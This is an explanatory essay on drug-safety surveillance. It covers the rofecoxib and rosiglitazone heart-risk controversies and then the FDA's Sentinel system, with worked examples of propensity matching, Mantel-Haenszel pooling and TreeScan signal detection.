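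Rofecoxib's label didn't change until April 2002, two years after Merck had the results. The FDA put the heart attack data under "Precautions" instead of the more prominent "Warnings", and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA office that approves new drugs, told the senators that such a change normally takes several months at most. David Graham, an epidemiologist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, said the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

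### The Kaiser study

Graham had begun a study of his own after VIGOR. He worked with Kaiser Permanente, which provides insurance and medical care to more than 6 million Californians and keeps computer records of their prescriptions, hospital stays and laboratory tests. Kaiser and the FDA paid for the study. He and his colleagues published it as *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005).

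The researchers ran a nested case-control study of 1,394,764 adults who had filled a prescription for rofecoxib or a related painkiller between 1999 and 2001. In 2.3 million person-years of follow-up, 8,143 of them went to hospital with a heart attack or died suddenly from a heart problem. The researchers matched each of these cases with up to four controls, who were patients of the same age, sex and region who had not had such an event by the date of the case's heart attack or death. They checked which painkiller, if any, each person was taking on that date.

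If a drug raises the risk, more of the cases than of the controls should have been taking it. Ten cases and eight controls were on high-dose rofecoxib, while 126 cases and 491 controls were on celecoxib, its main competitor. The odds ratio compares the two:

(10 / 8) ÷ (126 / 491) ≈ 4.9

For an event this rare, an odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks. The researchers' own odds ratio, which accounts for the matching, was 4.78. It fell to 3.58 after they adjusted for earlier heart disease, other medicines and similar differences between patients.

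| Drug | Cases | Controls | Adjusted odds ratio against celecoxib (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib, more than 25 mg a day | 10 | 8 | 3.58 (1.27–10.11) |
| Rofecoxib, 25 mg a day or less | 58 | 188 | 1.47 (0.99–2.17) |
| Rofecoxib, all doses | 68 | 196 | 1.59 (1.10–2.32) |
| Naproxen | 367 | 1,409 | 1.36 (1.06–1.75) |

The naproxen result undercut Merck's account of VIGOR. Naproxen users had, if anything, slightly more heart attacks than people who had stopped taking painkillers at least two months earlier (odds ratio 1.14).

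The study had weaknesses. The high-dose result rests on 18 people. The standard-dose result depends heavily on statistical adjustment, because the patients on celecoxib already had more heart disease. Before adjustment, the odds ratio was only 1.17. Kweder pointed out that standard-dose rofecoxib looked about as risky in this study as two old painkillers, naproxen and diclofenac, which made it hard to single out rofecoxib.

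Kaiser's files also lacked good information on smoking, family history and over-the-counter aspirin, any of which could confound the results. To check, the researchers telephoned a random sample of controls, of whom 817 took part. Among those on rofecoxib, 7% smoked and 23% took aspirin, compared with 9% and 19% of those on celecoxib. Differences this small could not explain a threefold risk, but confounding is harder to rule out for an odds ratio of 1.47.

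Gilmartin also objected more broadly that observational studies had for years suggested that hormone therapy protected women's hearts, until randomised trials found the opposite. He said, correctly, that observational studies of rofecoxib disagreed with one another. But according to Graham, Merck had held the results of one with nearly identical findings since at least November 2003.

One of Graham's co-authors, Wayne Ray, had been a paid consultant to Pfizer, which sold celecoxib, and to lawyers suing over rofecoxib. Graham said a large team had designed the study with safeguards against bias.

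### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck's own trial finally led it to stop selling rofecoxib. The trial, APPROVe, tested whether 25 mg a day would prevent colon polyps, a possible new use for the drug. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, among the trial's 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 on placebo. The trial's outside safety board alerted Merck in late September 2004, and Merck withdrew the drug on September 30.

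APPROVe answered the two objections that had kept rofecoxib on sale. It used a placebo, so nobody could credit naproxen for the difference, and it tested the dose most patients took. Merck said the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. The New England Journal of Medicine later corrected the published report, and the journal's statistical consultant said the data could not show that shorter courses were safe, according to NEJM Clinician (2006).

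Graham had presented the Kaiser results at a conference in France five weeks before the withdrawal. When a senator asked whether the results had influenced Merck's decision, Gilmartin said they had not.

The FDA claimed some credit for APPROVe. In *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.*, Kweder (2004) attributed the trial's findings to the agency's vigilance in requiring long-term trials. Singh called the discovery a fortunate coincidence, because Merck had designed the trial to win approval for a new use of the drug. Both accounts are partly right. After VIGOR, the FDA insisted that Merck monitor heart problems in its continuing trials, but it never ordered a trial mainly to measure them.

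### What the FDA's staff told the Senate

Graham and his managers gave the Senate very different accounts of how the FDA had handled the Kaiser study. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, said his draft had concluded that nobody should use high-dose rofecoxib. He said managers threatened to keep him from presenting it unless he changed that conclusion, and he softened the wording. Eight days before the withdrawal, one manager called the study "a scientific rumor".

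Kweder wrote that FDA scientists had raised ordinary questions about the study's design and that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily. In their view, the data did not justify telling patients never to take the high dose, and the label already advised against using it for more than five days. Managers had also been waiting for a full report. Graham delivered his first draft on September 30, the day Merck withdrew the drug.

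Graham blamed the way the FDA was organised. The office that had approved a drug also decided what to do if it later proved dangerous, so acting against the drug meant admitting its own mistake. His own office could only make recommendations. He also objected that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. Kweder thought the existing system worked very well, but told the senators she had no objection to an independent safety office.

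They also disagreed about how many people rofecoxib had harmed. Graham estimated 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States, using the risks found in Merck's own trials instead of those in his study. US pharmacies had dispensed about 107 million prescriptions, nearly 18% of them for the high dose. If each lasted about 25 days, patients spent roughly 1.3 million person-years on the high dose and 6 million on lower doses. VIGOR implied four extra heart attacks on the high dose for every one that would have happened anyway, and APPROVe implied one extra on the lower doses:

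(1.3 million × 4) + (6 million × 1) = 11.2 million

Multiplying this by the normal rate of heart attacks, which other studies put at between 7.9 and 12.4 per 1,000 person-years, gives Graham's range.

Kweder replied that these were products of a mathematical model, not real deaths, and that death rates in VIGOR had been about equal in the two groups. The estimate does assume that everyone on the high dose faced the fivefold risk found in one trial, a figure with a very wide margin of error. Graham's lower estimate, based on the Kaiser results, was nearly 28,000.

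### Rosiglitazone and the trials on GSK's website

Outsiders investigated rosiglitazone mainly through trials run by its maker, GSK, which they could see because of a lawsuit over a different drug. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for concealing trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children and adolescents. GSK settled and agreed to post summaries of its drug trials on a public website.

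Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and his colleague Kathy Wolski used those summaries for *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes* (2007). They combined 42 trials covering about 28,000 patients. Patients on rosiglitazone had 86 heart attacks and those in the comparison groups had 72, for an odds ratio of 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). Rosiglitazone was then one of the best-selling diabetes drugs in the world, and its sales fell sharply.

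To calculate that ratio, Nissen and Wolski compared patients within each trial before combining the results. This matters because the trials differed greatly in length and in how they divided their patients. Some short trials with hardly any heart attacks gave rosiglitazone to most participants, while one long trial with many heart attacks gave it to only a third. Adding all the patients together therefore makes the drug look safer than it was in the individual trials. In those raw totals, 0.55% of the about 15,600 patients who took rosiglitazone had heart attacks, compared with 0.59% of the about 12,300 who did not take it.

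Critics more convincingly pointed out that most of the trials were short, that their investigators had not set out to look for heart problems, and that the summaries did not show when each heart attack happened. Nissen and Wolski's method also left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack. Diamond, Bax and Kaul included those trials in *Uncertain Effects of Rosiglitazone* (2007) and obtained odds ratios of around 1.3, which chance could explain.

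But GSK's own pooled analysis, which it gave the FDA in 2006, had also shown about 31% more heart attacks and other problems from poor blood supply to the heart. The FDA analyzed individual patients' records and estimated the increase at about 40%. These analyses used many of the same trials, so they did not confirm the risk independently, but they showed that Nissen and Wolski's result was not just a product of crude data. In 2010 Nissen and Wolski updated their analysis to cover 56 trials and found an odds ratio of 1.28, which was still statistically significant.

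### Medicare records against the sponsor's trial

Graham then compared rosiglitazone with its closest rival, pioglitazone, using records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. *Risk of Acute Myocardial Infarction, Stroke, Heart Failure, and Death in Elderly Medicare Patients* (2010) followed 227,571 patients aged 65 or over for up to three years. Patients on rosiglitazone had 27% more strokes, 25% more heart failure and 14% more deaths than those on pioglitazone. They also had 6% more heart attacks, but chance could explain that difference.

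This was awkward for the drug's critics, because the meta-analysis had warned about heart attacks. They could reply that the study counted only heart attacks that brought patients to hospital, so someone who died of one at home counted only as a death. Medicare's files also contained little about smoking, weight or blood sugar. Graham and his colleagues answered that the two groups looked very similar on everything they could measure, as one would expect, since doctors used both drugs for the same purpose. But the study began in 2006, and after the publicity of 2007 some doctors may have considered their patients' heart risks when choosing between the drugs.

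GSK relied on RECORD, a trial that European regulators had asked for when they approved the drug. It randomly assigned 4,447 patients to add either rosiglitazone or another standard drug to their treatment, and followed them for an average of five and a half years. In the results, published in 2009, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the comparison group had been hospitalized or had died from cardiovascular causes. Heart failure was twice as common on rosiglitazone, a risk that GSK already acknowledged.

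RECORD's weakness was that patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. A doctor who believed in the drug might be slower to refer a patient's chest pain to the committee that judged which events counted. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, went through case files in 2010 and found at least a dozen patients on rosiglitazone with serious heart problems that the trial had not counted. He concluded that such errors had mostly favoured the drug.

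In July 2010 the FDA presented all this to a panel of 33 outside advisers. Twelve voted to withdraw rosiglitazone, ten to restrict it, and most of the rest to keep it on sale with or without stronger warnings. That September the FDA limited it to patients whose diabetes other drugs could not control, while European regulators suspended sales. The FDA also ordered GSK to have outsiders re-examine RECORD.

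Researchers at Duke University did this, and GSK paid for it. They reassessed the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and their results, published in 2013, were nearly the same as the original ones. In November 2013 the FDA announced that it would lift most of the restrictions.

| Study | Who ran it | Heart attacks on rosiglitazone, relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval) |
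|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007 | Academics, using mostly GSK's trials | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) |
| Medicare study, 2010 | FDA and Medicare staff | 1.06 (0.96–1.18) |
| RECORD, 2009 | GSK | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) |
| RECORD, re-examined 2013 | Duke, paid by GSK | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |

The results in the table conflict less than the public argument suggested. RECORD's results were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in heart attacks to a rise of nearly 60%, so they could not rule out the 43% increase in the meta-analysis. They were more reassuring about heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths taken together, where the Duke team's upper limit was an 18% increase. The Duke team could correct mistakes in how events on file had been judged, but it could not add any events that doctors had failed to report.

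The evidence is still mixed. In *Updating Insights into Rosiglitazone and Cardiovascular Risk through Shared Data* (2020), Wallach and colleagues used patient-level data from 33 trials that GSK had since agreed to share. They found 33% more cases of heart attack, heart failure or death on rosiglitazone. The increase for heart attacks alone was 17%, which could be due to chance.

Outside researchers were warning of rofecoxib's heart risk by 2002, and Merck's placebo-controlled trial later confirmed it. GSK's trial of rosiglitazone did not confirm the outside warning about that drug, and the FDA eventually gave the trial more weight. In both cases the agency trusted a randomised trial over observational data, which gave the manufacturer running the trial great influence. GSK was also a doubtful source, since in 2012 it pleaded guilty to several federal charges, including failing to report some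 safety data on rosiglitazone to the FDA.

### The Institute of Medicine's report

After the rofecoxib withdrawal, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health, to review how the country monitors drug safety. Graham told the senators to expect nothing useful from it, because earlier reviews had all been about how to make safety staff fit in with the rest of the agency.

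The institute's report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), was much tougher than he predicted. It found that the FDA had too little money, unclear powers over approved drugs, and a poor relationship between the staff who approved drugs and those who monitored them. It recommended that safety staff join the team reviewing each new drug and share authority over decisions after approval. It did not recommend the separate safety agency that Graham and Psaty wanted.

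Several of its recommendations would have made a difference with rofecoxib. The FDA would gain clear power to order studies and label changes, and to fine companies that did not comply, so it would no longer have to spend two years negotiating a label's wording. Companies would have to register their trials and post the results publicly, which GSK was doing only because of its settlement. The FDA would also review the evidence on each new type of drug within five years of approval, and companies would limit advertising to consumers for the first two years.

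The report also recommended that the FDA do far more studies like the one Graham had done with Kaiser. The agency would routinely study large databases of health records, both in-house and through outside researchers, and actively monitor particular drugs instead of waiting for reports. The report recommended that Congress fund the extra work, preferably from general taxes rather than fees charged to drug companies. Congress enacted several of these proposals in September 2007, four months after Nissen and Wolski published their meta-analysis.

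## Sentinel: how the FDA queries insurers' records

Section 905 of the FDA Amendments Act, which Congress passed in September 2007, required the FDA to build a system for finding drug risks in electronic health data. Graham's study of rofecoxib had relied on a special arrangement with a single health plan, but Congress wanted a permanent arrangement with many. It set targets for the FDA to have access to data on 25 million patients by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012.

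The FDA calls this approach active surveillance. The agency chooses the question and counts the harm among everyone who took the drug, rather than waiting for reports as it does with FAERS. In its 2011 report to Congress, *The Sentinel Initiative*, the agency expected this approach to help most with common harms such as heart attacks and fractures.

### From Mini-Sentinel to the full system

In September 2009 the FDA hired Harvard Pilgrim, a Massachusetts health insurer with its own research institute, to build a small working version called Mini-Sentinel. More than 20 institutions joined. The agency ran a second pilot with Medicare and Medicaid, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Defense, whose partners agreed on a study plan and each wrote their own software to carry it out. In Mini-Sentinel, Harvard Pilgrim wrote one program that every partner ran, so if two partners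 got different results, it wasn't because their programmers had read the plan differently. The full system also used a single shared program.

The FDA nominally met both targets. In 2010 it said its partnerships would give it access to records on more than 60 million people, including records held by the federal agencies. Mini-Sentinel passed 100 million in 2011, according to the Sentinel Initiative's timeline. By July 2012 it held about 160 million patient identifiers, but Mini-Sentinel's summary of its database shows that these went back to 2000 and included people who had since left their health plans. Together they had more than 4.5 billion months of medical and drug coverage, or a little over two years each on average. Coverage that short can make it hard to detect a harm that takes five years to appear, even with records on 100 million patients.

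In 2012 Mini-Sentinel introduced reusable programs for routine questions, so that partners could answer them in weeks. The FDA made the full Sentinel System part of its regular work in 2016. Active Risk Identification and Analysis (ARIA), the part that fulfils Congress's mandate, consists of the partners' standardised data and the programs that analyse them. Harvard Pilgrim's research institute still leads the operations centre under a contract with the FDA. The FDA chooses the questions and reviews the work.

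### One query, step by step

Suppose the FDA wants to know whether a new diabetes drug causes more heart attacks than an older one. FDA scientists and the operations centre first write down exactly which patients to study, which drugs and events to count, and how long to follow each person.

The team then turns the drugs and the event into lists of codes. US pharmacies bill for medicines with National Drug Codes, which differ by manufacturer, strength and package size, so a single drug can have dozens. Hospitals bill with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The team lists every code for both drugs and the ICD codes for a heart attack, then decides whether to count a heart attack only when the hospital gave it as the main reason for a stay. These lists are tedious to compile and easy to get wrong. If the team forgets the code for a 90-day pack of the new drug, the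 program will count everyone who bought that pack as never having taken the drug.

The program can run everywhere because each partner keeps a copy of its records in the same layout, which Sentinel calls the common data model. It has separate tables for data such as dispensed drugs, diagnoses, procedures and deaths. The enrolment table supplies the denominator that FAERS lacks. According to Mini-Sentinel's description of the model, this table has a row for each unbroken period in which a person had the same medical and drug coverage. If someone had full coverage all year and no hospital billed for a heart attack, the analyst can reasonably assume that no hospital treated one. Without the coverage dates, the analyst couldn't rule out that the person had moved to another insurer partway through the year.

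Whenever partners refresh their data, they run software that checks more than 900 features and lists errors for them to fix or explain, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). The operations centre then sends partners the query program. Each partner runs it on its own computers and returns a summary, such as the number of patients, heart attacks and person-years on each drug. The centre combines the summaries and sends the result to the FDA.

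Patients' names and full records stay with the insurers. The FDA chose this design partly for privacy and partly because the people who hold the data understand its quirks. Each insurer also decides what to contribute to a query, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Major Moments in the Development of Sentinel*. The FDA therefore still depends on private companies. The Sentinel Initiative's list of data partners includes Aetna, Humana, Optum, several Kaiser plans, and Duke University, which supplies Medicare and Medicaid records. The list includes no drug manufacturers, and none of the steps above requires anything from the company that makes the drug.

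When a summary isn't enough, the FDA can ask partners for individual patients' histories, with the names removed, to see what happened before and after a diagnosis. It did this in 11 analyses between 2022 and 2024.

Many queries only count how many people took a drug or how often a harm occurred. In the same three years, more than 100 analyses were descriptive in this way, while fewer than 50 used the matching methods described below to compare drugs. Simple counts can still inform safety warnings. After a published case of severe low blood sugar in a baby on the beta-blocker nadolol, the FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell too low. It then approved new warnings for the whole class based on these results, FAERS, other published cases and poison-centre data.

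Sentinel is slower than the FDA hoped in 2010, when it expected to work in "near real-time". When the operations centre sent out a query on the diabetes drug semaglutide in August 2022, the study period had ended that February. A similar query in December 2025 used data up to the end of May. Insurers need time to settle bills, so recent records are incomplete. Spontaneous reports, by contrast, can reach the FDA within days.

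### Making the comparison fair

Sentinel's analysts usually study only new users, people who have recently started a drug. Suppose 1,000 people start the new diabetes drug, and 20 have heart attacks in the first three months and stop taking it. A study that samples people who are on the drug in month six would miss all 20 and include mainly people who tolerate it well, so the drug would look safer than it is. To identify new users, analysts look for people who had insurance coverage for some time without filling a prescription for the drug, and then filled one.

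They compare these patients with people who have just started another drug for the same condition. Comparing them with people on no drug would be misleading, because those people are often healthier, or see a doctor less often and so have fewer diagnoses on record. But like the comparison with naproxen in VIGOR, this one measures only the difference between two drugs, so it can't detect a harm that both cause equally.

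Confounding is still possible, for instance if doctors give the new drug mostly to heavier patients. Analysts deal with this by calculating a propensity score for each patient. The score is the probability that someone with that patient's recorded characteristics would get the new drug instead of the comparison drug:

propensity score = P(new drug | age, sex, diagnoses, other medicines, hospital visits, ...)

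Suppose a 60-year-old with obesity and a recent insulin prescription has a score of 0.7, meaning that seven in ten such patients start the new drug and three start the old one. The analyst pairs a patient who started the new drug with one who started the old drug and has nearly the same score. The two people in a pair may differ considerably, but across thousands of pairs the groups are similar in everything used to calculate the score.

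*Safety Signal Identification for Infliximab Biosimilars* (Maro, 2026) compared infliximab, a treatment for Crohn's disease and arthritis, with its biosimilars, which are close copies made by other companies. Of the patients on the original product, 16% had started it in 2017, compared with 0.2% of those on a biosimilar. Medical practice and billing habits change over the years, so a raw comparison would partly have measured differences between 2017 and 2022. The researchers therefore matched patients on their scores and on the exact year they started treatment. The matched groups were well balanced, but about a quarter of the 27,129 biosimilar patients had no suitable match and were left out.

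Propensity scores can only balance what the records contain, and insurance claims contain little information on smoking, weight or blood pressure. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* (Desai, Matheny and colleagues, 2021) describes the remaining confounding as a salient problem, especially in data with so little clinical detail. Sentinel researchers tested for it with varenicline and bupropion, two drugs that help people stop smoking, using medical records that included blood pressure, body mass index, smoking history and suicidal thoughts. Adjusting for claims data alone left almost no bias from these factors. But doctors prescribe both drugs for the same purpose to similar people, and the bias could be much larger where they save one drug for their sickest patients.

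The outcome codes need checking as well. A hospital might bill for a suspected heart attack in a patient who turns out to have severe heartburn. To validate a code list, clinicians read the medical charts of a sample of the patients it identifies and count how many had the condition. The share who did is the list's positive predictive value.

False cases distort a comparison more than missed cases do. Suppose the true rate of heart attacks is 2 per 1,000 person-years on the new drug and 1 on the old one, so the rate ratio is 2.

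| What the codes do | New drug | Old drug | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every real heart attack and nothing else | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Miss one real heart attack in five | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.00 |
| Find every real one, but add 0.5 false ones per 1,000 person-years | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |

Missed cases, like uniform underreporting in FAERS, don't change the ratio, but they make the result less precise. False cases move the ratio towards 1, which makes a dangerous drug look safer. Analysts therefore tend to prefer a strict definition that misses some real cases over a loose one that includes false ones. They also have to repeat the validation as billing practices change.

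### Combining the partners' answers

Suppose two partners run the program on the diabetes drugs and return these invented results:

| | Heart attacks on the new drug | Heart attacks on the old drug | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | 40 in 20,000 person-years | 60 in 40,000 person-years | 1.33 (0.89–1.99) |
| Partner B | 15 in 10,000 person-years | 30 in 30,000 person-years | 1.50 (0.81–2.79) |

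The obvious way to combine them is to add everything up:

(55 / 30,000) ÷ (90 / 70,000) ≈ 1.43

This is slightly wrong, because partner A's patients are at higher risk whichever drug they take. On the old drug, they have 1.5 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years, compared with 1.0 at partner B. Partner A also supplies 67% of the person-years on the new drug but only 57% of those on the old one. Merging the data therefore gives the new drug's group a larger share of high-risk patients, which makes the insurer another confounder. If the new drug were exactly as safe as the old one, the merged data would show a heart attack rate about 4% higher on the new drug.

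The Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard way to pool results, avoids this by comparing the drugs within each partner first. It multiplies each partner's heart attacks on the new drug by the person-years on the old drug, and vice versa, and divides each product by the partner's total person-years:

New drug: (40 × 40,000 / 60,000) + (15 × 30,000 / 40,000) = 26.67 + 11.25 = 37.92

Old drug: (60 × 20,000 / 60,000) + (30 × 10,000 / 40,000) = 20.00 + 7.50 = 27.50

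Rate ratio: 37.92 ÷ 27.50 ≈ 1.38

The pooled ratio lies between the two partners' ratios, closer to partner A's because A had more heart attacks. The gap between 1.43 and 1.38 is small, but it would grow if the partners' patients differed more in risk, or if one insurer covered the new drug generously and another hardly at all. Nissen and Wolski compared patients within each rosiglitazone trial to avoid the same problem.

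The calculation needs only four numbers from each partner, so patients' records can stay where they are. The FDA wants so many partners because more patients make the estimate more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled ratio runs from 0.99 to 1.93, so even with 145 heart attacks, chance could barely explain the difference. With twice as many patients and the same rates, the interval would be about 1.09 to 1.75, and chance would no longer be a good explanation.

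Splitting the data among partners can make data from small partners unusable. Each partner's patients need a propensity model, and the model fails if too few of them took the drug. The operations centre sent a semaglutide query to 13 partners in December 2025 but could use data from only seven, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Outcome Monitoring Following Ozempic Use in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*. The other six had too few patients on the drugs for the model to work.

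### Size and linked health records

| | April 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All patient identifiers since 2000 | 500.1 million | 541.5 million |
| Identifiers with both drug and medical coverage | 371.5 million | 405.0 million |
| People still accruing data | 128.7 million | 138.7 million |
| Person-years of data | 1.3 billion | 1.5 billion |
| People with at least one laboratory result | 73.2 million | 83.3 million |

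The 371 million figure, which the FDA often quotes, is larger than the population of the United States. It counts identifiers, and a person who changes insurer may get a new one, as the Sentinel Initiative notes beside its 2024 statistics. Dividing the person-years by the identifiers gives an average of about three and a half years of data per identifier. A patient who took a drug under one insurer and developed cancer under the next would probably appear in Sentinel as two unrelated people. The number of people still accruing data, 128.7 million, is a better measure of how well the FDA can use Sentinel to monitor a newly approved drug.

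In the last few years Sentinel has filled some of the gaps in its records. By linking Medicare and Medicaid data to the National Death Index, it raised the number of cause-of-death records from 4.2 million to 82.4 million. With records like these, Graham's Medicare study of rosiglitazone might have been better able to count fatal heart attacks that happened at home. New Medicaid data also more than doubled the number of births for which Sentinel can link a mother's prescriptions to her baby's health.

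A bigger Sentinel project addresses the missing clinical detail by linking insurance claims to doctors' electronic records for the same patients. Claims cover care from any provider who bills the plan, but contain little detail about each visit. Doctors' records often include blood pressure readings, smoking habits and free-text notes, but they usually miss care that the patient received elsewhere. The network covers more than 21 million people through two commercial data companies, TriNetX and HealthVerity, and 4.5 million through four academic and health-system partners, whose notes researchers can read with few restrictions.

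One early study used these records to examine whether a class of diabetes drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors causes acute pancreatitis. The FDA had earlier judged that ARIA could not answer this question, because claims codes identify pancreatitis poorly. Researchers found the cases with an algorithm that Kaiser Permanente Washington had developed from its medical records, and could also account for smoking and alcohol misuse. They concluded that an increase in risk was unlikely. For a study of the asthma drug montelukast, another project used software to search more than 17 million clinical notes on about 109,000 people with asthma for psychiatric problems. It found considerably more patients with such problems in the notes than in the claims.

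The linked network is still much smaller than the claims database, so it may not have enough patients to study a rare harm of a new drug. It works best for harms that are hard to recognise but fairly common.

### What the public can see

The FDA publishes the results of all ARIA analyses, and the code for those that compare drugs to estimate an effect. Between 2022 and 2024 it posted 221 sets of results and 39 packages of code. It keeps some early work confidential. For example, the operations centre's list of safety signals under evaluation includes combined hormonal contraceptives without giving the suspected harm.

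Publishing the code lets outsiders repeat a study on different data. Canada's Drug Agency did this with one of Sentinel's analyses of semaglutide, using Canadian records. According to its summary, the agency identified a similar set of possible problems and, like the FDA, judged that none was a sign of increased risk. Outsiders rarely test a manufacturer's analysis of its own trial this way. But they can't rerun the Sentinel analysis on the original patients' records, because those stay with the insurers.

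### TreeScan

The queries described so far start with a suspicion, which may come from a spontaneous report or from the manufacturer's own trials. In 2011 the FDA said it would focus on these queries first because searching without a specific suspicion would produce too many false alarms. But in Section 905 Congress had also asked for a system that identifies risks, and the FDA now uses free software called TreeScan to look for them without starting from a suspicion.

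TreeScan is named for the tree that ICD diagnosis codes form. A broad code such as K80 (gallstones) branches into K80.2 (gallstones without an inflamed gallbladder) and then into K80.20 (the same, without a blockage). If a drug causes slightly more cases under each of several narrow codes, the increase may be obvious only when those cases are counted together, so TreeScan tests the broad codes as well as the narrow ones.

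Suppose analysts have paired patients on a new drug with similar patients on another drug. If the drugs are equally safe, each new diagnosis is as likely to occur on one as on the other. If 30 patients are diagnosed with gallstones, the chance that 24 or more of them are on the new drug is then about 1 in 1,400. Such a result is less convincing when many outcomes are tested. Sentinel's pilots tested about 83,000, and if each had 30 cases, chance alone would put 24 or more on the new drug for about 60 of those outcomes.

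TreeScan corrects for this by giving each code a score that rises as the split becomes less likely to be chance. When c of n cases are on the new drug, and c is more than half of n, the score is:

c × ln(c / (n/2)) + (n − c) × ln((n − c) / (n/2))

The score for 24 cases out of 30 is about 5.8. The software then creates thousands of imaginary data sets by simulating a coin toss for every diagnosis, and records the highest score anywhere in the tree in each one. A real score triggers an alert only if it beats the highest score in at least 95% of the imaginary data sets. An alert therefore requires a higher score than chance alone usually produces anywhere in the tree.

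This protects well against false alarms but makes small risks in rare outcomes hard to find. Under a strict correction for 83,000 tests, 30 cases would have to split about 28 to 2, a fourteenfold risk, to raise an alarm. With 3,000 cases, an increase of about 20% would be enough. TreeScan's own threshold is somewhat more lenient, because many codes overlap or have hardly any cases, but the method is still best suited to common harms.

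### The pilots and what followed

The FDA tried TreeScan on three drugs in 2022. Maro (2024), in *Signal Identification Studies in Sentinel*, gives the details.

| Drug | Comparison | Patients | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide (Ozempic), for diabetes | People starting sitagliptin, another diabetes drug | 134,007 matched pairs | Nausea and vomiting, diarrhoea, constipation, stomach pain, obesity, abnormal weight loss, metabolic problems, sleep apnoea |
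| Erenumab (Aimovig), for migraine | The same patients at a different time | 63,412 or 77,152, depending on the time window | Constipation, headache, abnormal brain scans, "other" disease of the brain's blood vessels, sepsis, pneumonia, cough, COVID-19 |
| Filgrastim-sndz (Zarxio), which raises white blood cell counts | People starting Neupogen, the original product | 43,009 matched pairs | Arthritis in several joints, leg pain, disorders of the peripheral nerves |

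An alert is only a statistical result, so staff first check for a simple explanation. They review the drug's label and the medical literature, and check whether the diagnosis might be the reason the patient took the drug, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Signal Detection Refinement Activities within FDA Sentinel System* (2023).

The semaglutide results show why this step matters. Nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea are known side effects, so it is a good sign that TreeScan found them without anyone specifying them in advance. But it also flagged obesity, which a drug that makes people lose weight is unlikely to cause. The FDA concluded that many patients were probably taking Ozempic to lose weight, so their doctors had more reason to record obesity and sleep apnoea, which often goes with it. Matching had not fully removed this difference. A scan uses one general set of propensity scores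 for thousands of outcomes, whereas a study of a single harm can adjust for that harm's particular causes.

The erenumab pilot used a self-controlled design, which compares each patient's health soon after starting a drug with the same patient's health at another time. Genes, sex and long-standing habits can't confound the comparison because they don't change, but factors that change over time can. The alerts for COVID-19, cough, pneumonia and sepsis, for example, most likely reflected an outbreak of the virus. The design also can't detect a risk that rises and stays high. The FDA examined individual patients' histories behind the alert for disease of the brain's blood vessels and found little reason to suspect the drug.

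The filgrastim-sndz alerts needed no follow-up. The FDA took no action on any of the three drugs but considered the pilots successful enough to make TreeScan part of its routine monitoring. It then scanned five more widely used products, including the eczema drug dupilumab and the flu drug baloxavir.

Two analyses have since produced alerts that the FDA investigated as possible new safety signals. It closed both investigations in the first stage, a review of the information already available, because staff saw no need for a full evaluation. The operations centre doesn't name the drugs in its account.

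Maro describes one follow-up in more detail, for risankizumab, which treats psoriasis and Crohn's disease. TreeScan found a cluster of gallstone diagnoses 9 to 11 days after patients started the drug, at about 15 times the expected rate. The patients' histories suggested a harmless explanation. They had gone into hospital with more serious problems, and scans ordered by their doctors had happened to show gallstones. Two other analyses of risankizumab, which didn't look for clusters in time, had found nothing.

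By the end of 2024, TreeScan had scanned eight products without finding a harm that led the FDA to act. The infliximab study, which Maro reported in 2026, produced no alerts. The operations centre says the results mostly match those of the manufacturers' trials, which could mean that the trials had caught the main risks of these drugs. But TreeScan would probably have missed some kinds of harm, because the pilots left out cancer and pregnancy and the infliximab study followed patients for at most six months. Two of the products scanned so far were also copies of older drugs, so few surprises were likely.

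I think it's too early to call TreeScan a failure, since eight products is a small sample and a safe drug should produce no new signals. It has picked out known side effects from tens of thousands of diagnoses without a report from a doctor or a manufacturer, but it has not yet given the FDA the first warning of a harm that later proved real.

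## Dabigatran and the GLP-1 drugs: checking reports against insurance claims

Spontaneous reports can lead the FDA to suspect that a drug causes harm, and insurance claims can then show how often that harm occurs among everyone who takes the drug. The agency used both for the blood thinner dabigatran (Pradaxa) after it received thousands of reports of bleeding, while Sentinel was still a pilot. It did so again when it received reports of suicidal thoughts in patients taking semaglutide and similar drugs for diabetes and obesity.

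### The bleeding reports

In atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, blood can pool in the heart and form clots that travel to the brain and cause a stroke. For decades doctors prevented these strokes with warfarin, which also makes patients bleed. *Dabigatran, bleeding, and the regulators* (Moore, Cohen and Mattison, 2014) cites a study in which warfarin accounted for a third of older Americans' emergency hospital admissions for side effects. Patients on warfarin need blood tests, sometimes twice a month, so that doctors can adjust the dose.

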